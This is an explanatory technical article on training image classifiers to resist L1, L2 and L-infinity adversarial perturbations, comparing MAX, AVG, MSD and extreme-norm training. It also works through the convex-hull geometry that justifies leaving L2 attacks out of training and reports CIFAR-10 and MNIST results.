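# Cheaper training for robustness to L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks: fine-tuning and extreme-norm methods

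## Why robustness to several norms is expensive to train

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. With image classifiers, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. For example, a classifier can mistake a cat for a frog after each colour value in the picture is shifted by at most three percent of the full range. The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the model at every step and trains it on the resulting images.

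A model trained to withstand faint changes spread over the whole picture will often fail when an attacker changes a dozen colour values strongly. Researchers have known since 2019 how to train against several kinds of change at once, but their methods take two to three times as long as ordinary adversarial training, which is already far slower than training without attacks.

### Measuring a perturbation

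To a classifier, a colour image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel and colour channel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures in ten classes, have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. A perturbation is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. A norm measures how large that second list is, and the three common norms disagree about what "large" means. Take an image of only four numbers and the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0):

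| Norm | What it measures | Size of the example | Usual radius, CIFAR-10 | Usual radius, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 | 12 | 255 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.04 | 8/255 | 4/255 |

A threat model is the set of perturbations that an attacker may apply. Here, a perturbation's size in a given norm can be at most a fixed radius ε, so the perturbed images form a ball around the original image. The table uses the radii that Croce and Hein used in their 2022 paper *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. Most of the literature uses the same radii for CIFAR-10, but those for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, vary more between papers.

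With these radii, no ball contains another. An L-infinity attacker can change all 3,072 values by 8/255, which gives an L1 size of about 96, eight times the L1 limit. An L1 attacker can change twelve values from 0 to 1, and each of those changes is about 32 times the L-infinity limit. The L2 ball extends outside both of the others. It allows a single change of 0.5, which exceeds the L-infinity limit, and a perturbation of the same L2 size spread evenly over the image has an L1 size of nearly 28, above the L1 limit of 12.

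### Training and testing against an attacker

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. For a model *f* with weights θ, training images *x* with labels *y*, a loss ℓ and a threat model Δ, the trainer looks for

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i).$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation δ that raises the current model's loss the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack returns. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each input value, takes a step that raises the loss, and moves the result back into the ball if it has left.

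The right step depends on the norm. For L-infinity, it moves every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. For L2, it follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. For L1, it changes only the few values where the gradient is largest.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack in one threat model. Union accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under the attacks in all the threat models considered. This is the model's accuracy against an attacker who can choose the most effective norm for each image, and it cannot exceed the lowest robust accuracy for any single norm.

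Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on images where the one used failed. Most papers therefore use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its step size automatically, run with different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest misclassified point, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. Croce and Hein had to test large models in three norms each, so they ran only the two APGD versions, which earlier work had found accurate enough on adversarially trained models.

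### What training on one norm leaves open

Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on L-infinity attacks alone. It reached 83.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.1% robust accuracy in L-infinity. In L1 it kept 7.7%, and its union accuracy was therefore 7.7% as well. They also trained the same architecture from scratch on each norm in turn and averaged three runs (all values are percentages):

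| Trained on | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

The L2 model's union accuracy is lower than its accuracy against any single attack, because some images are misclassified only under the L1 attack and others only under the L-infinity attack. Accuracy under the L2 attack also varies much less with the training norm than accuracy under the other two. It is at least 59.7% for every training norm, and most of the lost accuracy is under the L1 and L-infinity attacks.

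Scale does not close the gap. Croce and Hein tested a far larger network, a WideResNet-70-16 trained on L-infinity with extra data, and it has 65.6% robust accuracy in L-infinity and 8.1% in L1. The extra capacity and data added 17 points in L-infinity and almost nothing in L1.

Nor has the gap gone away in the models that people can download today. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models from the public leaderboard RobustBench and from the original sources. They used 1,000 fixed images per model and norm, and on CIFAR-10 the usual radii. Eleven of the CIFAR-10 models trained on L-infinity keep between 51.0% and 67.8% in that norm, between 58.4% and 71.1% in L2, and between 4.7% and 16.5% in L1. (A twelfth scores zero in all three norms, its own included, so it tells us nothing about transfer.)

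With 1,000 images, chance could move such figures by two or three points, but the smallest drop from L-infinity to L1 in any of the eleven is 34.6 points. A stronger set of attacks that Scionis and colleagues built changes none of the eleven L1 figures by more than 1.3 points. Both groups also tested an L-infinity model by Engstrom and colleagues, and their results agree to within 0.3 points in every norm.

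The audit gives no union accuracies, although a model's union accuracy cannot exceed its L1 accuracy. Some of the models are years old (the Engstrom model dates from 2019), so the results describe publicly available models rather than the best that current training can achieve. The audit's ImageNet radii, 40 for L1 and 3 for L2, differ from those of Croce and Hein, so the results cannot be compared directly. An L1 radius of 40 allows much smaller perturbations than their 255, yet five of the ten ImageNet models, all trained on L-infinity, still have less than 9% accuracy under L1 attacks.

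*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a smaller gap. Across ten L-infinity models, accuracy in the worst norm was on average 23.5 points lower than L-infinity accuracy. This probably understates the gap, because the L1 part of the test used a single attack at radii from 1 to 10 and did not include radius 12.

### Why the norms compete

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that, for some data, no model, however good, can become robust in every norm by training on only one.

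Their construction has two classes, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label with some fixed probability and its opposite otherwise, and *d* weak features, each a noisy number whose average is shifted towards the label by a small amount η, proportional to 1/√*d*. If a classifier uses only the strong feature, L-infinity noise smaller than 1 cannot flip that feature, but an L1 attacker can use its whole budget to reverse it. If a classifier instead adds up all the weak features, an L1 attacker needs a budget that grows like √*d*, but an L-infinity attacker only has to shift every weak feature by 2η.

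For any classifier, the average of the error rates against L-infinity perturbations of size 2η and L1 perturbations of size 2 is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

Photographs don't have this structure, and Tramèr and Boneh offer the result as a hint about real data, not a proof. The conflict was milder in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Models trained on several attacks usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher in each norm than models trained only on that norm. A model can therefore be usefully robust to both L1 and L-infinity attacks, but it has to be trained on both, which takes more computation.

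### MAX, AVG and MSD

Tramèr and Boneh proposed the two obvious extensions of adversarial training. MAX runs a separate attack in each norm and trains on whichever result has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{p \in \{1,2,\infty\}} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon_p} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i).$$

If each attack were perfect, this would be the exact min-max problem for the union of the three balls. AVG runs the same three attacks but trains on all the results, so that no computed attack goes to waste:

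$$\min_\theta \sum_i \frac{1}{3} \sum_{p \in \{1,2,\infty\}} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon_p} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i).$$

The choice between training on the worst case and averaging over the norms affects accuracy as well as compute. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reports that training on the worst case gives good union accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, whereas averaging preserves more clean accuracy but does not penalise the worst norm enough.

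Both methods search each ball separately. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, objected that such attacks don't use the space in the other balls, and that the resulting models are often strong in one norm and weak in another. They proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), a single attack that chooses the norm again at every step. It computes one gradient at the current perturbation, uses it to make a candidate step for each of the three norms, moves each candidate back into its own ball, and continues from the one with the highest loss. A perturbation can therefore begin as an L1 change and finish as an L-infinity one.

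Maini and colleagues reported 47.0% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for MSD, against at most 40.6% for the simpler combinations, but Croce and Hein later found that MSD and MAX performed about equally well. The 2026 audit includes a model by Maini and colleagues trained on all three norms. Its accuracy under L-infinity attacks is only 35.5%, so its union accuracy can be no higher. The audit used a slightly larger L-infinity radius than Maini and colleagues did (0.031 against 0.03), and AutoAttack may be a harder test than theirs.

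The cost of all this follows from counting passes through the network. A forward pass computes the model's output and loss; a backward pass computes the gradient. Each step of a single-norm attack needs one of each, and the weight update that follows needs one more of each. For attacks of ten steps, the count per batch of images is roughly this:

| Method | Attacks | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total relative to one norm |
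|---|---|---|---|---|
| One norm | 1 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| MAX | 3 | 31 | 31 | 2.8 |
| AVG | 3 | 33 | 33 | 3 |
| MSD | 1 | 31 | 11 | 1.9 |

AVG takes slightly more compute than MAX because its weight update uses three attacked copies of each image instead of one. MSD needs fewer backward passes because all three candidate steps share a gradient, but it still needs three forward passes per step to compare them. The count crudely assumes that forward and backward passes take equal compute, but the epoch times Croce and Hein measured show about the same ratios.

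It also assumes that attacks in every norm need the same number of steps. In practice, L1 attacks converge more slowly. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein used 15 steps for L1 attacks and 5 for L-infinity attacks, so a batch attacked in L1 takes nearly three times as much computation as one attacked in L-infinity.

MAX, AVG and MSD date from 2019 and 2020, and Croce and Hein's comparison from 2022. Later methods use them as baselines. The table suggests several ways for those methods to reduce computation. They can drop a norm, as extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT) does by never attacking in L2 and running just one attack per batch, in L1 or L-infinity. An earlier scheme, stochastic adversarial training (SAT), draws from all three norms. Methods can also start from a model that is already robust in one norm and train it briefly, or replace some of the attacks with a learned noise generator,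 as MNG-AC does. Methods that keep every norm can still use fewer steps per attack, because the number of steps multiplies almost every entry in the table.

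## The geometry: what L1 and L-infinity robustness imply for L2

E-AT saves computation by training only on L1 and L-infinity attacks, although the L2 ball extends outside both the L1 and L-infinity balls. Whether the trained model can still resist L2 attacks depends partly on geometry. If no perturbation in the L1 or L-infinity ball changes a classifier's answer for an image, how large must an L2 perturbation be to change it?

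Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, derived two lower bounds on the L2 radius within which a classifier robust to L1 and L-infinity attacks must also be robust. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the bound for any classifier is about 0.22, which is less than the standard L2 radius of 0.5. The bound for affine classifiers, whose decision boundaries are flat, is about 0.61. E-AT relies on the larger bound, and therefore on the assumption that neural networks behave enough like affine classifiers.

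Both results apply when ε∞ < ε₁ < *d*ε∞, where *d* is the number of values in an image. Outside that range, one ball contains the other, so training on the larger ball alone would cover both. The usual CIFAR-10 radii are well within this range.

### The largest L2 ball inside the union

If we know only that a classifier is correct throughout the L1 and L-infinity balls around an input, a perturbation is guaranteed to be safe only if it lies in at least one of the balls. The guaranteed L2 radius is therefore the L2 length of the shortest perturbation outside both.

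To leave the L-infinity ball, a perturbation needs at least one entry larger than ε∞. To leave the L1 ball, its absolute entries must sum to more than ε₁. The shortest way to do both is to set one entry to ε∞ and spread the remaining ε₁ − ε∞ evenly over the other *d* − 1 entries, because an even spread has the smallest Euclidean length for a given sum. This puts the perturbation exactly on the edge of both balls, and its length is

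$$r_{\text{union}} = \sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}.$$

For CIFAR-10 this comes to 0.2182. (Croce and Hein's 2022 paper gives 0.2188, using a simplified formula that is slightly too high.) The corresponding perturbation changes one colour value by 8/255 and each of the other 3,071 by about 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. An L2 budget of 0.5 is more than twice what an attacker needs to get outside both balls.

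Larger images make this worse because the attacker can spread the change over more values and reach the same L1 norm with a smaller L2 norm. The guaranteed L2 radius therefore shrinks as *d* grows. On ImageNet, at the common input size of 224 × 224 pixels, the formula gives an L2 radius of 0.66 for the L1 and L-infinity radii that Croce and Hein use, below the L2 radius of 2 that they want.

In practice, L2 attacks do find perturbations outside both balls. In 2019 Croce and Hein attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with radii of 2 for L1, 0.1 for L2 and 2/255 for L-infinity. None of the perturbations found by the L2 attack were inside the L1 ball, and 16% were inside the L-infinity ball. The remaining 84% were outside both, so robustness to L1 and L-infinity attacks would not, by itself, have ruled them out.

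### The convex hull

The larger radius comes from filling in the gaps between the balls. In two dimensions, the L-infinity ball is a square and the L1 ball is a diamond with the same centre. Suppose the square reaches from −1 to 1 along each axis and the diamond's tips are 1.5 from the centre. Each shape's four corners then stick out through the sides of the other, so together they form an eight-pointed star with notches between neighbouring points.

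The largest circle that fits inside the star has a radius of 1.12 and touches the bottoms of the notches. A rubber band stretched around the star would form an octagon. This octagon is the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains both. The largest circle that fits inside it has a radius of 1.34, about a fifth larger.

The octagon matters because an affine classifier that is robust in both balls is also robust in their hull, and therefore in every L2 ball that fits inside the hull. An affine classifier gives each class a score that is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, so the boundary between two classes is a straight line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. If the whole star lies on the correct side of a straight line, so does the octagon, because the line cannot enter a notch without cutting off one of the points beside it.

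Filling the notches helps much more in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, the largest L2 ball inside the hull can have up to 5.3 times the radius of the largest one inside the union. For MNIST digits, which have 784 values, it can have up to 3.8 times the radius. The hull's advantage is greatest when ε₁/ε∞ equals √*d*, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, ε₁/ε∞ is 382.5 and the hull's L2 ball has 2.8 times the radius of the union's.

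### Proof for an affine classifier

Croce and Hein derived the exact radius by examining the flat faces of the hull. For L2, a few lines of algebra give the same result.

Take two classes and a classifier that computes *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* and answers according to the sign. Let *m* be its score for a correctly classified image, counted as positive. An attacker has to lower the score by *m*. With an L1 budget, the best plan is to spend everything on the value with the largest weight, which lowers the score by ε₁‖*w*‖∞. With an L-infinity budget, it is to shift every value by ε∞ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε∞‖*w*‖₁. Robustness in the two balls therefore means

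$$\epsilon_1 \|w\|_\infty \le m \quad \text{and} \quad \epsilon_\infty \|w\|_1 \le m.$$

The sum of the squared weights cannot exceed the largest weight times the sum of all the weights, taken without their signs:

$$\|w\|_2^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 \;\le\; \|w\|_\infty \|w\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{m^2}{\epsilon_1 \epsilon_\infty}.$$

An L2 attacker does best by moving straight against *w*, and reaches the boundary after a distance of *m*/‖*w*‖₂. By the inequality above, that distance is at least

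$$\sqrt{\epsilon_1 \epsilon_\infty}.$$

With more than two classes, the same argument applies to each pair made up of the correct class and one other class, with *w* as the difference between the two classes' weights.

This bound is very nearly exact, and the small discrepancy explains the one odd term in Croce and Hein's formula. Both inequalities become equalities only if all the non-zero weights are equally large and there are exactly ε₁/ε∞ of them. On CIFAR-10 that would be 382.5 weights, and a classifier cannot have half a weight. The worst it can do is to have 382 equal weights and one more that is half as large. In general, let α be the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. The worst case then has one weight that is α times as large as the others, and working out its sum of squares gives

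$$r_{\text{hull}} = \frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}}.$$

When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, α is zero and the formula reduces to √(ε₁ε∞). Otherwise the radius is larger than √(ε₁ε∞). In the two-dimensional example it rises from 1.22 to 1.34, but at the CIFAR-10 radii the increase is only 0.03%.

This guarantee is the best possible for affine classifiers in general, because a classifier with these worst-case weights satisfies both robustness conditions and still fails just beyond *r*_hull. The perturbation that fools it changes 382 values by almost exactly 8/255 each, so its L1 norm is almost exactly 12. It lies very close to where the surfaces of the two balls meet, so it barely differs from perturbations already available to the L1 and L-infinity attackers.

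The formula does not depend on the number of values in the image either, because the worst-case classifier uses only 383 of them. This is why the hull radius does not shrink as images get larger, while the union radius does.

Croce and Hein proved the result for every norm between L1 and L-infinity. For the norm L*p*, with *q* defined by 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1, the radius is

$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{\left(\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\right)^{1/q}},$$

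and setting *p* = *q* = 2 gives the L2 formula above.

### The radii for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

With the radii from the 2022 paper, the formulas give:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L1 radius ε₁ | 12 | 255 |
| L-infinity radius ε∞ | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| ε₁/ε∞ | 382.5 | 16,256.25 |
| α | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Largest L2 ball in the union | 0.218 | 0.657 |
| Largest L2 ball in the hull | 0.614 | 2.00001 |
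| L2 radius wanted | 0.5 | 2 |

For CIFAR-10, the hull calculation with the 2022 paper's formula and radii gives 12/√(382.5 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 12/√382.25 = 0.6138. The paper prints 0.6178, which seems to be a slip, and later rounds it to 0.62. The difference doesn't matter because both figures are well above 0.5.

For ImageNet, ε₁ε∞ = 255 × 4/255 = 4, so its square root is 2. The α term adds about 0.00001. Croce and Hein describe the result as "almost exactly 2", and they also test an L2 radius of 2.

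On both datasets, the target L2 radius is larger than the radius guaranteed for every classifier but smaller than the one guaranteed for affine classifiers. Leaving L2 attacks out of training is therefore justified only to the extent that the trained network behaves like an affine classifier near the images.

### Where the argument stops

A neural network's boundary can bend into a notch of the star and misclassify points there, even while every point of the star stays on the correct side. In the two-dimensional picture, the point (1.05, 0.6) lies in one of these notches. It is outside the square because its largest coordinate exceeds 1, and outside the diamond because its coordinates add up to 1.65. But its distance from the centre is 1.21, which puts it well inside the octagon's circle. Training on the square and the diamond does not directly penalize the network for misclassifying this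 point.

The theorem still holds in a limited form for ReLU networks, a common type. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is an affine function. The input space therefore divides into many flat-sided regions, and the network is affine within each. These regions are convex, so if the region around an image contains both balls, it also contains their hull, and the L2 guarantee is exact.

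If the region is smaller than that, Croce and Hein get a weaker guarantee. They measure the L1 and L-infinity distances from the image to the nearest hyperplane, counting both the sides of the region and the decision boundaries of the affine function inside it. Substituting these distances for ε₁ and ε∞ in the hull formula gives a lower bound on the L2 perturbation that can change the answer. They also used this result to build a certified training method that pushes the hyperplanes away from the training images, but they later wrote that it works only for small networks and relatively small radii.

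The networks that E-AT is meant for are far from this ideal. They are large, and the radii are several times those that Croce and Hein certified on CIFAR-10, which were 2 for L1 and 2/255 for L-infinity. The ResNet-18 models in the 2022 comparison use softplus, a smooth variant of ReLU, so they are not exactly affine anywhere. Applying the argument to these networks relies on a conjecture by Croce and Hein, who expect the hull result to hold at least approximately for neural networks. They also suggest that this behavior is the most efficient use of a network's capacity when it has to be robust in both L1 and L-infinity. They call the resulting L2 radius a rule of thumb.

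Tramèr and Boneh report evidence on both sides. They studied an attacker who adds a perturbation using a share β of the L1 budget to one using a share 1 − β of the L-infinity budget. The set of all such sums is the convex hull of the L1 and L-infinity balls. They proved that, against a linear classifier, this attacker does no better than one who must choose a single norm for each image. The proof extends to models that are linear within both balls around each data point.

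They also showed that the conclusion can fail completely for non-linear models. In some versions of their artificial classification task, a non-linear model can resist L1 and L-infinity attacks, but no model can resist the mixtures. So robustness in the two balls does not in general imply robustness in their hull. We can only hope that the implication holds approximately for networks trained on real images.

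Tramèr and Boneh ran one experiment on mixing L1 and L-infinity attacks. They took a CIFAR-10 model trained with MAX on both attacks and tested it on 1,000 images at roughly half to two thirds of the usual radii. Accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker had to pick one norm per image and 58.0% when the attacker could mix them. Mixing L-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts, a combination that is stronger even against linear classifiers, lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%.

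Tramèr and Boneh took the three-point drop as agreement with the linear prediction. That seems fair, though a better mixing attack might have caused a larger drop. The test is also stricter than necessary to justify leaving out L2, since the L2 ball fills only part of the hull and a model could fail elsewhere in the hull without losing any L2 robustness.

The proof also ignores the limits on pixel values. An L1 ball of radius 12 includes changing a single value by 12, but a real attacker has to spread that change over at least twelve values. Surviving every real L1 attack is therefore a slightly weaker condition than the proof requires. This hardly matters for the worst-case weights, because 382 of them are equal and it makes almost no difference which of the corresponding values the attacker changes, provided those values can change enough without leaving the allowed range.

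### When L2 can be left out

Croce and Hein turn the theorem into a rule for training. If the hull radius is larger than the L2 radius wanted, train only on L1 and L-infinity attacks. If it is smaller, the geometry gives no reason to expect enough L2 robustness, and the L2 attacks should stay in. Apart from the tiny α correction, the condition is

$$\epsilon_2^2 < \epsilon_1 \epsilon_\infty.$$

The CIFAR-10 radii satisfy the condition comfortably, at 0.25 against 0.376. With the other two radii unchanged, the L1 radius could fall from 12 to about 8 before the condition failed. The ImageNet radii only just satisfy it, since both sides equal 4. If an ImageNet network's decision boundary bends into the hull at all, some images may fail under L2 attacks near the full radius of 2 even though they withstand the L1 and L-infinity attacks.

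Whether the hull covers the L2 ball depends on the radii, which evaluators choose. In 2019 Croce and Hein chose their L1 radii so that √(ε₁ε∞) came out slightly above the L2 radius they wanted. They also chose the ImageNet L1 radius of 255. In other common settings, the hull radius is smaller than the L2 radius. On MNIST the usual radii give a hull radius of about 1.7, compared with an L2 radius of 2. On ImageNet, the 2026 audit by Scionis and colleagues uses an L1 radius of 40 and an L2 radius of 3. Combined with an L-infinity radius of 4/255, that L1 radius gives a hull radius of 0.79, so there is no geometric reason to leave L2 out of training for those radii.

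When the condition holds, an affine classifier that withstands both the L1 and L-infinity attacks on an image also withstands the L2 attack on it. Its L2 accuracy is therefore at least as high as its union accuracy over the other two norms, and adding L2 to the test cannot lower the union accuracy. But the theorem doesn't cover images on which either of the other attacks succeeds. A network that satisfied the rule perfectly could therefore still have much lower L2 accuracy than a model trained on L2, without any loss of union accuracy.

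## Measurements of L2 robustness in trained networks

No theorem guarantees that a deep network follows the affine rule, but we can test whether trained networks behave as if they did. Croce and Hein ran three tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They counted how often the L2 attack does the most damage during training, measured the L2 robustness of a model trained without L2 attacks, and varied the two training radii while keeping their product fixed. Results on MNIST and at unusual CIFAR-10 radii cover the opposite case, where the hull radius is smaller than the L2 radius.

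### How often the L2 attack wins

Croce and Hein recorded how often the highest-loss attack, which MAX trains on, came from each norm in each epoch. It was most often an L-infinity attack, three to four times less often an L1 attack, and almost never an L2 attack. They found the same pattern when they counted the norms chosen at each step of MSD training.

With an affine classifier, the L2 attack would never win at all. For two classes and weights *w*, the L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks can lower the correct class's score by ε₁‖w‖∞, ε₂‖w‖₂ and ε∞‖w‖₁. Since ‖w‖₂² is at most ‖w‖∞‖w‖₁,

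$$(\epsilon_2\|w\|_2)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_2^2}{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}\,(\epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty)(\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1).$$

At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the fraction is 0.25/0.376, or about two thirds. The square of the L2 drop is therefore smaller than the product of the L1 and L-infinity drops, so at least one of those two is larger than the L2 drop. This is true for any weights if we ignore the limits on pixel values.

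For example, if the 3,072 weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the largest weight is about 3.7, the Euclidean length is about 55, and the sum of the absolute weights is about 2,450. The L-infinity attack can then lower the score by 77, the L1 attack by 44 and the L2 attack by 28, which is the same ranking as in the counts.

The counts depend somewhat on how well each attack works. All the attacks had ten steps, and L1 attacks converge slowly, so a longer L1 attack might have been chosen more often. In MSD, the choice of norm also depends on the step sizes. Neither problem obviously explains why L2 was almost never chosen. But an L2 attack can fool the network even when another attack is chosen, so the counts are weak evidence about L2 accuracy.

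The measurements show that MAX and MSD train on hardly any L2 perturbations. MAX uses about a third of its attack computation on the L2 attack but nearly always discards the result.

### L2 accuracy without L2 training

To measure L2 robustness directly, Croce and Hein used the FAB attack from AutoAttack, which finds a distance to misclassification for each image, so a single evaluation gives the accuracy at every L2 radius. E-AT does not train on L2 attacks, but its accuracy curve is close to those of the methods that do, and to that of a model trained only on L2 attacks of radius 0.5.

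Croce and Hein take this as confirmation of the hull radius, which they put at 0.62. That is a little generous, because robust accuracy falls gradually as the radius grows and the curve has no reason to change at 0.62 in particular. What the curves do show is that leaving out L2 attacks costs little L2 robustness. The figures at the usual radius of 0.5 are averages of three runs. The last column is L2 accuracy divided by clean accuracy, the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack (all values are percentages):

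| Trained with | L2 attacks in training | Clean | L2 | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | none | 84.0 | 59.7 | 71 |
| L1 only | none | 85.9 | 64.9 | 76 |
| E-AT | none | 81.9 | 66.4 | 81 |
| MAX | almost none | 80.4 | 66.0 | 82 |
| SAT | a third of batches | 83.9 | 68.0 | 81 |
| L2 only | every batch | 88.9 | 68.7 | 77 |

E-AT's L2 accuracy is 2.3 points lower than the L2-trained model's. E-AT also misclassifies more unperturbed images, but of those it classifies correctly, a larger share stay correct under L2 attack. On a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the gap in L2 accuracy widens to 4.7 points (66.2% against 70.9%), though the share that stay correct is again higher for E-AT (83% against 80%).

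This is only weak evidence for the hull account, because training on L1 alone already gives 64.9%. Adding L-infinity attacks gains another 1.5 points, or about five points in the share surviving. The bell-curve example suggests why L1 training alone helps so much against L2 attacks. If such a classifier withstands every L1 attack of radius 12, its score has a margin of at least 44, and an L2 attacker needs a radius of about 0.8 to overcome that. The hull radius of 0.61 is guaranteed even for the worst possible weights, and a real network's weights may be far from the worst.

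### Changing the radii but not their product

The hull radius is almost exactly √(ε₁ε∞), so it barely changes if one training radius doubles and the other halves, but the radius of the largest L2 ball inside the union of the two balls does change. Croce and Hein used this difference to distinguish between the two accounts.

They fine-tuned copies of a ResNet-18 trained on L-infinity attacks with E-AT for three epochs, each with a different pair of radii. The pairs ranged from an L-infinity radius of 16/255 with an L1 radius of 6 to an L-infinity radius of 4/255 with an L1 radius of 24. The hull radius was about 0.61 for every pair. They report that the union-only radius ranged from 0.13 to 0.44 (the exact formula gives 0.12 and 0.43).

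The L2 radius a network can withstand should more than triple between the extremes if robustness to L1 and L-infinity attacks protects it only inside the two balls, and should stay the same if the protection extends to their convex hull. The measured L2 curves barely differed, and Croce and Hein attribute the small drops to lower clean accuracy.

One weakness is that all the copies came from the same network, which had 59.8% L2 accuracy before any fine-tuning. Three epochs may be too few to pull their L2 curves apart. Jiang and Singh provide a way to check this, although they ran their experiments for another purpose. They trained separate ResNet-18 models from scratch with E-AT at eight unusual pairs of radii, always testing at an L2 radius of 0.5. The table adds Croce and Hein's result for the usual pair, 8/255 and 12, and orders the models by hull radius:

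| L-infinity radius | L1 radius | Union-only L2 radius | Hull L2 radius | Clean | L2 | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 87.2 | 64.1 | 74 |
| 4/255 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 86.8 | 66.4 | 76 |
| 8/255 | 6 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 85.5 | 67.9 | 79 |
| 8/255 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 84.6 | 67.7 | 80 |
| 8/255 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 82.2 | 67.5 | 82 |
| 8/255 | 15 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 81.9 | 66.9 | 82 |
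| 8/255 | 18 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 81.0 | 65.8 | 81 |
| 12/255 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 77.5 | 64.0 | 83 |
| 16/255 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 69.4 | 58.7 | 85 |

Two pairs of rows have the same hull radius but different union-only radii. In both pairs, a slightly larger share of images survives for the model with the smaller union-only radius, the opposite of what we would expect from the union account. In the five rows with an L1 radius of 12, the union-only radius barely changes, but the share of images that survive rises from 74% to 85% as the hull radius grows. These models had no common starting point, so the objection to the fine-tuning test does not apply to them.

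The rise in the last column may have another cause. Training with larger radii lowers clean accuracy, and the images the model still classifies correctly are probably easier. L2 accuracy itself peaks in the middle of the table. It also changes by less than four points as the hull radius goes from 0.31 to 0.75, so nearly identical L2 curves are less surprising than they would be if L2 accuracy were very sensitive to the training radii. The sweep appears to have one run per setting, so gaps of a point or two may be noise.

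All these tests used small images, and all but the WideResNet comparison used one small architecture. ImageNet inputs have about 150,000 values instead of 3,072, and the usual ImageNet radii barely satisfy the condition for leaving L2 out. The fixed-product test would be more informative on ImageNet, but neither group ran it.

### MNIST: a hull that is too small

On MNIST the usual radii are 0.3 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. The hull radius is only about 1.7, so by Croce and Hein's rule the L2 attacks should stay in. Croce and Hein trained the small convolutional network that Maini and colleagues had used, and tested it with the full AutoAttack. The results for SAT, E-AT and the fine-tuned models are means over several random seeds; Maini and colleagues supplied the AVG, MAX and MSD models:

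| Method | Union | L2 | L-infinity | L1 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 training, then 5 epochs of E-AT | 56.2 | 65.9 | 60.6 | 63.8 | 97.4 |
| L2 training, then 3 epochs of E-AT | 54.6 | 67.8 | 57.5 | 62.0 | 96.9 |
| SAT | 53.9 | 65.7 | 62.0 | 61.3 | 98.6 |
| E-AT | 50.6 | 56.4 | 69.0 | 61.1 | 98.7 |
| MSD | 48.7 | 66.6 | 63.7 | 51.0 | 98.2 |
| AVG | 21.1 | 60.8 | 58.6 | 22.5 | 99.1 |
| MAX | 20.3 | 59.9 | 39.4 | 25.6 | 98.6 |

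E-AT's L2 accuracy is 9.3 points lower than SAT's, and its union accuracy is 3.3 points lower. L2 is now its weakest norm. The L2 gap is large compared with the spread between E-AT runs (standard deviation 3.9 points), but the union gap is not. The best single runs are closer, at 55.3% for SAT and 54.4% for E-AT. A simpler version of E-AT, which gives both attacks equal probability instead of favouring the one that currently succeeds more often, does worse, with 50.2% L2 accuracy and 45.9% union accuracy.

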